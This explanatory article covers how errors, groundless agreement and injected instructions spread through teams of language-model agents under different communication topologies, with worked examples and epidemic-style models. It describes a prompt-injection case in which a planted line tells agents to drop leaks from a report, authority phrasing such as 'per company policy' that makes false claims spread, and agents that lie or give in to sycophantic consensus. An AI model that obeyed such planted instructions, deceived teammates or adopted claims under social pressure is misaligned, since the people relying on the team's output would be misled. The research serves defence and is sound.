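# Communication topology and error cascades in teams of language model agents

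## What is a team of language model agents, and what does its topology decide?

A team of language model agents is a group of AI programs that work on one task and pass their results to one another. Each agent combines a large language model, which takes in text and produces more text, with software that lets it use tools such as a file editor or a web search. Some teams have two or three members, while *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents at the AI company Anthropic that wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours.

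The communication topology of a team is the pattern of who reads whose output. It matters for safety because a mistake does more damage when other agents read it and build on it, and so does a groundless agreement or an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a document. Topology limits how far any of these can spread. Only experiments can show how far they do spread within those limits, and the results often disagree, partly because researchers use the same names for different topologies.

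### Agents, contexts and edges

*TopoDIM* (2026) describes an agent as a base model with a role (say, maths solver), a set of tools and a context. The context, which matters most for how errors spread, is all the text the model takes in when it produces its next output: its instructions, the conversation so far, the results of its tool calls and anything received from other agents. Two agents can run on the same model and still have quite different information, because each has its own context.

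In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) built teams whose agents share neither internal reasoning nor chat history. The agents exchange information only by sending messages, which the software inserts into the recipient's context, or by writing files to a shared folder, which other agents can open. Either way, the next agent gets only the text, not the reasoning or source material behind it. If an agent misreads a number in a blurred table and passes it on, the next agent gets the number with no sign that the table was blurred.

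Researchers draw such a team as a directed graph, with a node for each agent and an arrow, called an edge, for each channel. An edge from j to i means that agent i reads agent j's output. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) records the edges in a matrix $A$, in which $a_{ij} = 1$ if agent j's output enters agent i's context and 0 if it does not. Row i therefore lists the agents that i reads (its in-neighbours), and column j lists the agents that read j. *Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes the same relation with the indices reversed, writer first and reader second, which matters when comparing equations across papers. Text can get from one agent to another only by following edges, so the graph shows which agents a given agent's error could reach.

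An agent can read an error without adopting it. Xie and colleagues count a false claim as adopted only if the agent's output entails it or the agent's conclusion would no longer hold without it. An agent that mentions the claim in order to reject it has not adopted it. The graph therefore determines which agents are exposed to an error, but adoption also depends on other factors, such as the model and the evidence available to the agent.

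### Five structures and one false figure

Suppose six agents, A1 to A6, write a report on a town's water supply. According to the utility's records, the town loses 18 percent of its water to leaks. A2 misreads a digit and writes 38 percent. The team's communication topology decides which other agents read the wrong figure.

In a **pipeline**, each agent reads only the output of the one before it. *ST-EVO* (2026) gives the example of ChatDev, in which agents take roles in a software company and work through a project in sequence. When A1 through A6 form a pipeline, A3 reads the false 38 percent figure and drafts a section around it. A4 reads the draft and recommends that the town replace its water mains first. A5 edits, and A6 writes a one-page summary that keeps the recommendation but drops the number. A6 has still adopted the false figure, because the recommendation depends on it. A1 collected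 the records and might have caught the error, but it doesn't read any of the later agents' work.

In a **hierarchical team**, one or more coordinating agents assign work and collect the results. With a single coordinator the graph is a star, and most messages pass through the coordinator, which is the hub. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, takes this form when it delegates subtasks to subagents. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) lists this arrangement among the multi-agent systems then in use. If A1 is the coordinator, A2 sends its section only to A1, so at first only A1 reads the false figure. A1 can stop the error there by checking the records. If it instead copies the figure into an outline for the whole team, A3 to A6 read it one step later. A2 also reads the outline and may mistake its own number for confirmation. With more levels of coordinators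 the star becomes a tree, and the figure has to pass through several coordinators to get from one branch to another.

A **flat team** consists of peers who exchange messages without a coordinator. If every peer can message every other, the graph is a full mesh. A group chat works this way, and the survey *Large Language Model Agent* (2025) cites the one in AutoGen, a framework for building agent teams. In a group chat, all five of A2's colleagues would read the false figure at once. A flat team can also have fewer connections. In *AgentsNet* (2025), agents exchange messages in rounds, and only with their immediate neighbours on a graph. If the six agents formed a ring, A2's figure would reach A1 and A3 in the first round and A5 only in the third. Flat teams may also be harder for current models to work in. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that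 agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a defined request and response, but have trouble working with long-lived peers when there is no clear hierarchy.

In a **debate**, the agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise over several rounds, and then a vote or a judge decides. ReConcile is one such system. A debate can have the same edges as a full mesh, but each agent has already written its own answer when it first reads the others'. Suppose all six agents have looked up the losses from leaks, and five of them have written 18 percent before they see A2's false figure of 38. Each of the five can compare A2's figure with its own, and A2 reads five answers that contradict it. Debate systems vary in what the agents show each other. *Large Language Model Agent* places ReConcile among systems whose agents see only their peers' finished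 decisions, whereas agents in MAD (multi-agent debate) can also see the reasoning.

A **blackboard** is a shared workspace that all agents read and write instead of sending direct messages. The idea dates from the 1980s, and *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025) revived it for language models. In each round of that system, a control unit picks which agents act, and each of them reads the whole board into its context and writes its output back. Once A2 posts the 38 percent, it stays on the board until somebody removes it, and every agent that acts in the meantime reads it, even one that first acts in the last round.

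The number of links gives a first idea of how these structures differ. A pipeline, a star or any other tree of n agents has n − 1 links, which is five in the example. A full mesh has a link for every pair, so it has n(n − 1)/2 links, or 15 in the example. A blackboard is effectively a full mesh, although it has only six connections, one from each agent to the board. The board only stores text, so it can't leave out a doubtful number as a coordinator can, and each of the six agents can read what the other five write. Replacing the board with direct links from every writer to every reader gives 30 one-way edges, two for each pair.

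| Structure, six agents | Links | One-way edges between agents | Direct readers of A2's figure | Steps to the last agent it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 5 | 5 | A3 | 4 (A1 never reads it) |
| Star, A1 as coordinator | 5 | 10 | A1 | 2 |
| Full mesh, or debate on a full mesh | 15 | 30 | all five others | 1 |
| Blackboard | 6, all to the board | 30, by way of the board | all five others | 1 |

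The gap widens quickly as teams grow. A full mesh of 1,000 agents would have 499,500 links. Martin's team instead used a shared database, which takes 1,000 connections and still lets any agent read any other agent's notes.

### What the graph leaves open

Four other properties of a team are easily mistaken for its graph: the order in which agents speak, the rule that combines their outputs into one answer, their roles and authority, and the number of messages they may exchange. Each can change while the graph stays the same. Published comparisons often change them along with the graph, so nobody can tell which change caused a difference in results.

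Speaking order causes the most confusion over topology names. In the "chain" of *COOP²* (2026), the agents speak one after another, but each broadcasts to everyone who follows. With six agents, that makes 15 one-way edges, compared with five in a pipeline, and four agents read A2's false figure directly instead of one. In the chain of *Topology Matters*, neighbours read each other in both directions, so A1 would see the figure too. *ST-EVO* classes MetaGPT, a system whose agents write software together, as a chain. The survey *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents* (2024) and, after it, *DiLLS* (2026) file it under shared message pools, because its agents publish messages to a common pool and subscribe to those that concern their role. Both labels are defensible, since "chain" describes the order in which the roles work and "pool" describes the route the text takes, but the route is what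 matters for following an error.

A team's decision rule can be varied while its graph and messages stay the same. Suppose the debate about the leaks ends with five agents at 18 percent and A2 still at 38. A vote gives 18, but if A2 is the judge, the answer is 38. Han and Zhang ran this kind of comparison on their blackboard. In one version a "decider" agent gave the answer; in the other all agents answered and the system chose the answer most similar to the rest. Average scores over six benchmarks were 81.68 and 81.65, so the rule hardly mattered there. Han and Zhang attribute this to the agents having mostly reached consensus by the end. Unanimity can't be the whole reason, since on a set of competition mathematics problems all agents agreed in only 29.4 percent of cases and the two rules still scored within 0.2 points of each other.

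Other experiments vary topology along with other factors, so its effect cannot be isolated. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) compares a chain of 12 agents, a star of four agents around a judge, and a mesh of four agents that ends in a majority vote. If errors grow more in the chain than in the mesh, the cause may be the chain structure, the eight extra agents, or the lack of a vote.

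Roles and authority are harder to separate from wiring, because the usual vocabulary doesn't clearly distinguish them. The survey *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (2025) defines a hierarchical team by its distinct roles and levels of authority, or who may tell whom what to do. Two teams at Anthropic show that this can imply little about who reads what. Martin's 1,000 agents had a strict hierarchy of one lead and 999 helpers. The 16 agents in Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* had no coordinator and claimed tasks by writing small text files into a shared code repository. Despite this difference in authority, the two teams had similar wiring, since both worked through a store that every member could read. In Martin's team, a wrong note from one helper could therefore reach another without the lead seeing it.

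The nine-agent team of Srinivasan and colleagues has the same mixture. One manager is linked to each of eight coders, and the coders are not linked to one another, so the links form a star. But all nine agents also share a workspace, so a coder can open a file that another coder wrote. In some experiments, Srinivasan and colleagues assigned responsibility for safety to one coder, to every coder or to the manager. They did this by rewriting prompts and kept the links the same, so any change in behaviour between those versions must come from something other than the graph.

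A larger message budget, with more rounds, gives the agents more chances to correct an error but also more chances to adopt it, and it costs more to run. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) counts communication overhead as the number of agents times the number of rounds, using debate rounds for a decentralized team and coordinator rounds for a centralized one. Six agents over three rounds have an overhead of 18 in both cases, but the amount each agent reads differs. In each round, an agent in a full-mesh debate reads five outputs, while a worker in a star reads one. A study that runs its mesh for five rounds and its star for one is comparing message budgets at least as much as structures.

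### What spreads, and how researchers classify the failures

Errors, agreement and injected instructions can all travel along the same edges, but they need different things from the agent at the receiving end.

An error spreads when another agent relies on it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline whose later stages committed to a confident probability without checking that the evidence from earlier stages had any substance. An error could pass down the pipeline without any stage being persuaded of it, because each stage took its input as given.

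Agreement spreads when agents change their answers because other agents hold a different one. In another case from the same paper, agents criticised one another's forecasts, and those with a correct minority view abandoned it under pressure to agree. Inter-agent sycophancy is the tendency to agree with other agents for reasons other than their evidence. A team has reached a false consensus if most of its agents hold the same false claim and keep holding it. Xie and colleagues make this measurable by requiring that the share of adopters pass a set threshold and stay above it for a set number of rounds. Agreement can also do harm without any new error. If four of the six agents in the water example had copied the 38 percent from A2, a later reader would find five agents in agreement and could easily mistake them for five independent checks, although only one agent had misread the table.

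Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. It spreads when the agent obeys it and passes it on. Suppose one of the utility's documents contains a line telling any AI system that reads it to leave leaks out of the report and to repeat the line in its output. If A2 complies, the next agent receives the line as part of A2's work. Checking facts against the records would expose the 38 percent, but it does little against a command, which is neither true nor false. Whoever wrote the command also did so deliberately and can reword it if it fails.

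The most common scheme in this literature for classifying failures after a run is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues introduced in 2025 in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. With expert annotators, they closely analysed 150 traces, which are full logs of a team's run, and identified 14 failure modes in three groups. The first group covers flaws in the system's design, such as agents disobeying the task specification or repeating steps. The second covers misalignment between agents, such as an agent withholding information or ignoring what another agent has told it. The third covers verification, where the team checks its work badly or not at all. Annotators agreed well on the labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (the measure corrects for chance, and 1 is perfect agreement), but this figure comes from only 15 traces that three people labelled independently.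 Cemri and colleagues also released a dataset of more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven frameworks.

MAST classifies what went wrong in a run but doesn't measure how many agents the fault spread to. Its failure modes also fit some spreading failures better than others. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* places the overconfident pipeline under verification and the collapsed minority under misalignment between agents. No single mode matched a third case, in which the agents anchored on a midpoint as they moved towards consensus.

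The systems behind the taxonomy also limit where it applies. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), their agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace, and three of the failure modes (loss of conversation history, conversation reset and step repetition) presuppose a shared process and do not arise among agents that each keep a private state. In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labelled part of the data by topology to test whether structure and failure type are associated. Of the 851 traces they labelled, 256 came from layered teams, 165 from centralized teams, 430 from shared message pools and none from flat, decentralized teams.

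## How does one agent's mistake become the whole team's answer?

One agent's mistake becomes the team's answer in four steps. The false claim enters another agent's context, that agent builds on it, later agents restate the result without its source, and the restatements then look like independent confirmation. Every agent after the first can do its part correctly and still pass the error on. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes much the same process, in which agents treat one another's outputs as premises, repetition reinforces a claim, and teams store and reuse unverified claims.

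### From a misread digit to apparent confirmation

In the water example, A2 misread 18 percent as 38. Suppose the town pumps 10 million litres a day. A3 reads A2's section and calculates, correctly but from the wrong percentage, that the town loses 3.8 million litres a day to leaks. A4 reads A3's draft and writes that new mains would save 3.8 million litres a day. A4's text mentions neither the 38 percent nor the table that A2 misread, so a reader checking it has no figure to look up in the utility's records. A5 then reads both A2's section and A4's. The two sections agree, since 3.8 million litres is 38 percent of 10 million, and A5 concludes that two colleagues found the same loss.

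Much of the harm comes from the missing source, which a later agent would need in order to catch the mistake. Agents also fail to pass on their doubts. In an example from *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026), an agent is unsure it has picked the right company founder but still hands on a confident comparison of dates, so a later checking agent has no reason to look closer.

Repeated summarising makes the loss worse. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), agents worked out a set of rules and passed their notes along a chain of successors. All six models lost knowledge at the handoffs. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries, and writing each summary from the original record removed that part.

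In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) measured the effect of dropping a claim's source. They generated 100 sets of web pages about invented facts, and in each set every page ultimately relied on one weak origin, such as a forum post whose anonymous writer admitted to guessing. When they asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, directly about the sourcing, it recognised the problem in 97 sets. But when it answered from its own written summary, without the pages, it presented the claim as established in 76. The summary had lost the model's judgement of the source, and attaching that judgement cut the number to 3.

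Jiao and colleagues also tested whether models notice that agreeing pages share an origin. They gave twelve models matched sets of web pages in the same neutral wording. In one kind of set, the citations led back to a single origin, and in the other, to two independent ones. Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8 treated the two kinds decisively differently. GPT-4o called the claim established in all 100 sets of both kinds. The models would probably do worse with messages from teammates, because every page showed what it cited and a message like A4's doesn't.

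When several colleagues repeat a figure, how much A5's confidence should rise depends on how independent their errors are. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the exact effect for a simple case in which one source issues three reports, each right 65 percent of the time. If the reports err independently, three that agree raise the probability that they are right from 50 percent to 86 percent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the three count as only 1.7 independent reports, and the probability rises to 74 percent. If they are copies, they count as one report, and the probability is 65 percent however many copies there are.

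Telling agents to always count each source once is not a safe remedy, though. When reports from one source had independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed that instruction in all 744 test cases, and their answers moved further from the correct probability on average. An agent needs to know how other agents got their figures, and restating the figures removes that information.

Agents on a team are often similar to one another. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that three agents that share a model family, search results or upstream text may supply much less independent information than one would expect from three messages. It also found that a model adopts an error more often when it already considered that answer plausible. Agents built on the same model presumably find many of the same errors plausible, so they are poorly suited to correcting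 one another.

### A model of adoption

Xie and colleagues use an epidemic-style model to describe how a single false claim spreads. In this model, $s_i(t)$ is the probability that agent i holds the claim at round t. The coverage, $S(t)$, is the average of these probabilities over all agents. A coverage of 0.5 means that, on average, half the team holds the claim.

Two constants drive the model. The transmission probability β is the chance that one agent that holds the claim gets a given reader to adopt it in one round. The decay rate δ is the chance that an agent that holds the claim drops it in one round, whether by checking, correcting itself or forgetting. (Xie and colleagues have also built a defence that screens messages, which aims to lower β and raise δ.) With $a_{ij}$ equal to 1 if agent i reads agent j and 0 otherwise, the update from one round to the next is

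$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta\, a_{ij}\, s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The first term is the chance that agent i already holds the claim and keeps it. The second is the chance that it doesn't hold the claim and at least one colleague passes it on. Inside the square brackets, $\beta a_{ij}s_j(t)$ is the chance that agent j holds the claim and passes it to i, so each factor in the product is the chance that one colleague doesn't, and the whole product is the chance that none do. With β at 0.37, an agent that reads one adopter has a 37 percent chance of adopting the claim in that round, and an agent that reads four has a chance of $1-0.63^4$, or 84 percent.

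This formula makes two assumptions that matter for comparing topologies. First, it treats each colleague as an independent attempt at persuasion, although four colleagues who all copied A2 are closer to one attempt repeated. Second, it keeps δ the same whatever an agent's colleagues say, so A2 is no more likely to drop the 38 percent after reading five colleagues who all write 18 percent. Adding a link can therefore only raise adoption in this model, so the model can't be used to judge whether extra links do more good than harm.

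The growth condition comes from looking at the first few rounds, when hardly any agent has adopted the claim. All the $s_i$ are then small, their products are negligible, and the update simplifies to

$$\mathbf{s}(t+1) \approx \bigl[(1-\delta)I + \beta A\bigr]\,\mathbf{s}(t),$$

where $\mathbf{s}$ lists all the adoption probabilities, A is the matrix of links and I is the identity matrix. The spectral radius ρ(A), the largest absolute eigenvalue of A, is the factor by which the links multiply a signal per round in the long run. The claim then grows by a factor of about $1-\delta+\beta\rho(A)$ per round. This exceeds 1 exactly when

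$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta,$$

that is, when the links create new adopters faster than existing adopters drop the claim.

### Five agents and a codeword

To test the model, Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword in teams of five agents and let them exchange messages for five rounds, with 20 trials for each topology. They then fitted β and δ to the observed coverage. The table gives their results and the growth condition calculated from them.

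| Topology, five agents | β | δ | Final coverage | ρ(A) | βρ(A) | Does the condition predict growth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star, links in both directions | 0.67 | 0.000 | 1.00 | 2 | 1.34 | Yes |
| Full mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 0.98 | 4 | 1.48 | Yes |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | No |

The fitted curves lie close to the data, with typical errors of about three percentage points for the star and the chain and four for the mesh. This is weaker support for the model than it looks, because each fit adjusts two parameters to match four data points. Each fit also starts every agent at the average coverage observed in the first round, so it doesn't test whether the model can predict how the codeword spreads from the one agent that received it to the others. This matters a great deal in a chain, where a claim can reach every agent if it is planted at the first but no others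 if it is planted at the last.

The fitted values of β are another reason for caution. Xie and colleagues interpret β as the agents' susceptibility and use A to represent the effect of the wiring. If the two were separate, β should be about the same on every graph, but it ranges from 0.37 in the mesh to 0.92 in the chain. This may be because the four copies an agent reads in a mesh don't act as four independent attempts, which lowers the fitted β, or because a codeword is easier to overlook among four messages than in one. In either case, a β measured on one topology can't be used to predict how errors spread on another.

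### Working the growth condition by hand

The spectral radii in the table are easy to check by assigning each agent a positive number, then replacing each agent's number with the sum of the numbers held by the agents it reads. If every number is multiplied by the same factor, that factor is the largest eigenvalue, which is the spectral radius.

In the star, the hub starts with 2 and each of the four outer agents starts with 1. Each agent then replaces its number with the sum of the numbers it reads. The hub reads four ones and gets 4, and each outer agent reads only the hub and gets 2. Every number has doubled, so the spectral radius ρ(A) is 2. In the mesh, every agent starts with 1, reads four others and gets 4, so ρ(A) is 4. In general, a star of n agents has a spectral radius of $\sqrt{n-1}$ and a full mesh has one of n − 1.

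In the one-way chain, the first agent reads nobody and gets 0. At each step the remaining numbers move one place along and the last one drops off the end, so after five steps all are zero. This happens whatever the starting numbers are, so ρ(A) is 0. The condition isn't met because 0 is less than 0.005, so adoption should shrink slightly each round, but in the experiment the codeword reached 92 percent coverage.

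The mismatch arises because the condition detects self-reinforcing growth, whereas an error can spread down a chain even if each agent passes it on only once and no agent receives its own claim back. With β at 0.92, a claim that starts at the first agent has a $0.92^4$ chance, or 72 percent, of getting through four handoffs to the fifth agent.

Every graph without loops also has a spectral radius of 0, however many agents the error can reach. This includes a team in which a lead agent sends instructions to 999 helpers and reads nothing they write. An error can also appear to be confirmed without a loop. A5 found two sections that agreed because it read both A2 and A4, and no text ever came back to A2.

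The condition also fails to rank topologies by reach, as Xie and colleagues' fourth topology shows. This topology is the chain with a 30 percent chance of a link back between each neighbouring pair. A single such link makes a loop and raises the spectral radius to 1. With β at 0.85 and δ at 0.02, the condition would then predict growth, yet final coverage was 0.82, lower than in the plain chain. The condition is also little help with the star, because with δ at 0, any β above zero satisfies it. Xie and colleagues describe their spectral indicator as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk. For a team that runs only a few rounds, it is more informative to work out which agents an error can reach and in how many steps.

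### What a codeword cannot test

A codeword makes adoption easy to measure, since an agent counts as an adopter whenever its output contains the exact string. But because the string has no meaning, an agent can copy it without believing anything, and nothing in the task can contradict it. The decay rates near zero may therefore be weak evidence of how well agents correct real mistakes. The exact match also misses agents that rely on an error without repeating it. A6's summary in the water report, for example, would count as free of the error because it never gives the 38 percent figure.

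In a more realistic experiment, Xie and colleagues tested six widely used frameworks by placing a plausible but outdated notice about a move to a new data source in the first agent's instructions. In five frameworks every agent adopted the notice, and in LangChain, which the researchers ran as a pipeline, 89 percent did. Some teams included a reviewer, but the notice still spread. However, a notice in an agent's own instructions carries more authority than a figure from another agent.

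False claims inserted into ordinary messages rarely reached the final output. The success rate was near zero in most settings, although it reached 46.7 percent for MetaGPT on one set of strict rule-following tasks. Adding phrases such as "per company policy" to the same kind of claim raised the rate to between 85 and 100 percent in nearly every setting outside CrewAI. The agents were connected in the same way in both cases, so the wording of a claim can evidently matter more than the communication graph.

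The model also fits these attacks less well than it fits codewords, typically missing by about 17 percentage points. LangGraph and CrewAI both ran as stars, but the attacks succeeded in 99.7 percent of cases on LangGraph (fitted β = 0.47) and 42.2 percent on CrewAI (fitted β = 0.22), so neither rate could have been predicted from the star topology alone.

*When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents had real evidence to weigh against a false claim. Five agents each saw part of a story in which characters move an object around, and together they had enough information to work out where it ended up. They exchanged testimony and then held three rounds of public discussion in which every agent read all the messages. Across 120 stories and three models, most of the agents reached the right answer in 72.5 percent of runs when all were honest.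 When one important witness lied, this fell to 14.2 percent. Both figures exclude that witness's own vote. In about half of the failures, the majority settled on the false location, and in the rest the team reached no agreement.

Yan and colleagues also removed the lying witness partway through, but the honest agents kept citing the false testimony and then cited one another's citations of it. This is the context-reuse mechanism acting on a meaningful claim that agents had reasons to doubt. It is a harsher test than A2's slip, however, because the witness lied on purpose and was chosen for having seen the object's final position.

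### Other thresholds, and a ranking that came out backwards

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) uses a related threshold but models adoption in more detail. Each agent rebuilds its context every round from its neighbours' latest outputs. The chance that one agent adopts another's claim depends on how confident the source sounds, how far the two agents disagree and where they sit in the graph. If the matrix of these influences has a spectral radius below 1, false claims should fade.

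Jamshidi tested six agents, drawn from three models, on 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. In runs without planted errors, the amplification factor (the rate of false claims in the last round divided by the rate in the first) was 0.94, so the agents' ordinary mistakes became slightly rarer as they read one another's output. The factor rose to 1.28 when one compromised agent planted false claims in the first round. Context reuse therefore doesn't always amplify errors, and results from planted errors may not carry over to accidental ones.

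The threshold only partly worked. Jamshidi also calculates a reproduction number, the average total influence on an agent, which should be below 1 when false claims die out. For agents in a ring under attack, it was 0.86, but the measured amplification was 1.18. New false claims that agents add each round could explain the difference, since the threshold accounts only for the spread of existing ones.

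New errors probably also explain why a different spectral measure ranked topologies backwards. In *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Parks and Alharthi rescale each row of the graph's matrix to sum to 1, call the result P, and form the "successor representation" from it.

$$M = (I-\gamma P)^{-1} = I + \gamma P + \gamma^2P^2 + \cdots, \qquad \gamma = 0.9.$$

The matrix M adds up one agent's influence on another over any number of steps, with each further step counting 10 percent less than the one before. The researchers expected the spectral radius of M to indicate how far errors accumulate. They also paired the gap between its two largest eigenvalues with how fast agents agree, and its condition number with how sensitive the result is to a changed input.

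In one experiment, a small open-weight model updated a record 12 times, and the total error was the sum of the record's deviations from the correct value. The chain had the largest error, at 2,094, compared with 1,241 for the mesh and 1,184 for the star. The spectral radius of M had suggested that the chain would be safest, since it was 1 for the chain and 10 for both the star and the mesh.

Parks and Alharthi report rank correlations of −1.0 for the spectral radius, 0.5 for the eigenvalue gap and 1.0 for the condition number, but each comes from ranking only three topologies. Three items have only six possible orders, so a random ranking scores 1.0 one time in six and 0.5 or better half the time. The −1.0 should also be about −0.87, because the star and the mesh have the same spectral radius and therefore tie in rank. They acknowledge that three ranks offer essentially no statistical power.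 With 100 trials per topology, the chain's larger error is well supported, but these coefficients can't show that any spectral property predicts it.

They explain the reversal by the small error that every agent adds. In the chain, the next agent inherits all of that error. The star and the mesh combine four proposals at each step, and averaging four independent errors halves their typical size. The chain's total error should therefore be twice that of the others, and the measured ratios were 1.8 and 1.7. If the agents share a bias, as copies of one model may, averaging would help less.

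Parks and Alharthi then multiply the spectral radius by an averaging factor. This doesn't restore the correct order, although they state that it does. With their numbers, the chain stays at 1 and a factor of one half lowers the star and the mesh from 10 to 5, so the chain still looks safest. The averaging argument gives the correct order only without the spectral radius.

### Adding up the paths

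*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear model, REPA, that has no thresholds. It represents each call to an agent as a separate node, so an agent that speaks in three rounds appears three times. Because text passes only from earlier calls to later ones, the graph has no loops, and an error's total effect is a finite sum over the paths it can take.

To fit the model, Yu and colleagues run a team twice on the same question, once normally and once with a planted error. A judging model scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. It gives separate scores for factual errors, hallucinations, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance to the task. From these scores, the researchers estimate how changes in earlier outputs alter an agent's input and how the agent turns a changed input into a changed output. If z is the size of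 the planted error, the predicted change in the final answer is

$$\hat{y} = C\Bigl(\sum_{k=0}^{L} W^k\Bigr)MB\,z.$$

B maps the error to the agents that receive it, M describes how agents respond, W carries changes from one agent's output to the next, C selects the final answer, and L is the length of the longest path. Suppose there is a single type of error, the first agent's output changes by 0.5, and the second agent passes on 80 percent of that, or 0.4. If a final agent reads both outputs and adopts half of each change, its answer changes by 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45. The k = 1 term gives the 0.25 from the direct path, and the k = 2 term gives the 0.20 from the path through the second agent.

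Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six kinds of team, including sequential, hierarchical, debate and mesh designs, with three Qwen models. Across test conditions, REPA's predictions and the measured effects had an average rank correlation of 0.84. A regression from the planted error to the final answer, ignoring the steps in between, had a correlation of 0.47. REPA predicted the size of the effects only slightly better than the regression did, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26.

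Their benchmark, ErrPropBench-10, extends the test to ten sets of questions. Seven cover subjects such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, and three require combining facts from several documents. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 but ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, and the average error in size ranged from 0.02 to 0.49. REPA can therefore often be used to identify which conditions are worse, but not to estimate reliably how bad they are.

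These figures are of limited use for choosing a topology. Yu and colleagues fit REPA separately to each team design, so a designer would have to build and run a team before getting a prediction for it. The judging model also received information about the planted error, which could have influenced its scores even though it was instructed not to treat that information as evidence.

Their experiments also suggest that one agent's mistake often doesn't reach the team's answer. When they planted a factual error in a single agent's input, average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points, compared with 16 to 27 points when they planted it in the whole team's shared input. These figures aren't comparable with Xie and colleagues' coverage, because an error can appear in several agents' messages without changing the final answer, and an answer that was already wrong can't lower accuracy further.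 With the 14-billion-parameter model, the mesh answered only 38 percent of questions correctly without a planted error, and 8 percent with one in the shared input. In the water example, an error in the shared input would be a misprint in the utility's records, which all six agents would read before any of them had a correct figure to compare it with.

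## Does adding links between agents help or harm?

Every new link between agents gives the agent that reads another opinion to check against its own, but it also gives mistakes by the agent that writes another way to spread. In the water pipeline, A6 reads only A5's text. A link from A1 would show it the correct figure of 18 percent, while a link from A2 would show it the false figure of 38 percent.

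Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, model the benefit and harm of links together. They ask whether a team can have enough links for its agents to be accurate, but few enough that an error doesn't multiply. They find that under some conditions no team can meet both requirements.

### Four states and an invasion factor

The model tracks one false claim and classifies agents based on their messages. An agent is *susceptible* if it has neither received the claim nor kept a correction of it, and *exposed* if it has received the claim but hasn't repeated it. It is *infectious* if it asserts the claim, uses it or passes it on as true, and *corrected* if it has rejected the claim and still has access to the correction. A3 becomes exposed when it reads A2's section, and infectious when it uses the false percentage to calculate a loss of 3.8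 million litres.

An exposed agent can also reject the claim and move straight to the corrected state without passing it on. An infectious agent may correct itself later. An agent that loses its correction becomes susceptible again.

Two quantities determine how the claim spreads at first. The lifetime exposure τ is the average number of times an infectious agent exposes one particular neighbour before a correction ends the episode. The effective susceptibility q is the chance that such an exposure produces a new infectious agent. Together with the spectral radius ρ(A), they give the invasion factor:

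$$R = q\,\tau\,\rho(A).$$

The claim keeps spreading when R exceeds 1, a threshold like the one in Xie and colleagues' growth condition. If every agent has k neighbours, ρ(A) equals k, so each extra neighbour adds a constant qτ to the invasion factor.

### How many neighbours does an agent need?

For the benefit side, Niu and colleagues use a majority vote. Each agent has its own answer and reads one from each of its d neighbours. Every answer is right with probability p, which is above one half, and the errors are independent. The agent goes with the majority and breaks ties by chance, so its accuracy is

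$$Q(d) = \Pr\!\left[X > \tfrac{d+1}{2}\right] + \tfrac12 \Pr\!\left[X = \tfrac{d+1}{2}\right],$$

where X is the number of right answers among the d + 1. The minimum degree k\* is the smallest number of neighbours at which this accuracy reaches a chosen target.

Their example has 32 agents, each right 65 percent of the time on its own, and a target of 90 percent. Two neighbours raise an agent's accuracy to 71.8 percent and four raise it to 76.5, but the gains shrink from there. Fourteen neighbours give 88.7 percent and sixteen give 90.1, so k\* is 16. (A fifteenth neighbour alone adds nothing, because with an even number of answers its vote can at most produce a tie.)

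The two halves meet in one inequality. The spectral radius of a graph with two-way links is never smaller than the average number of neighbours. If every agent needs at least k\* neighbours, then any graph that meets the target has

$$R \ge q\,\tau\,k^*.$$

When the right-hand side is 1 or more, no graph can both meet the target and keep the error from multiplying. When it is below 1, every agent in the best graph has exactly k\* neighbours, if such a graph exists.

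With τ at 0.12, the answer for the 32 agents depends on how readily they adopt a claim.

| Effective susceptibility q | R with 16 neighbours | R in a full mesh (31 neighbours) | Numbers of neighbours that satisfy both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 1.24 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | 2.48 | None |

At q = 2/3, the error stays contained only with 12 or fewer neighbours, and accuracy with 12 is 87.1 percent. Rewiring can't fix this, so the designer has to either accept the lower accuracy or bring q below 0.52, for instance by making agents check claims before repeating them.

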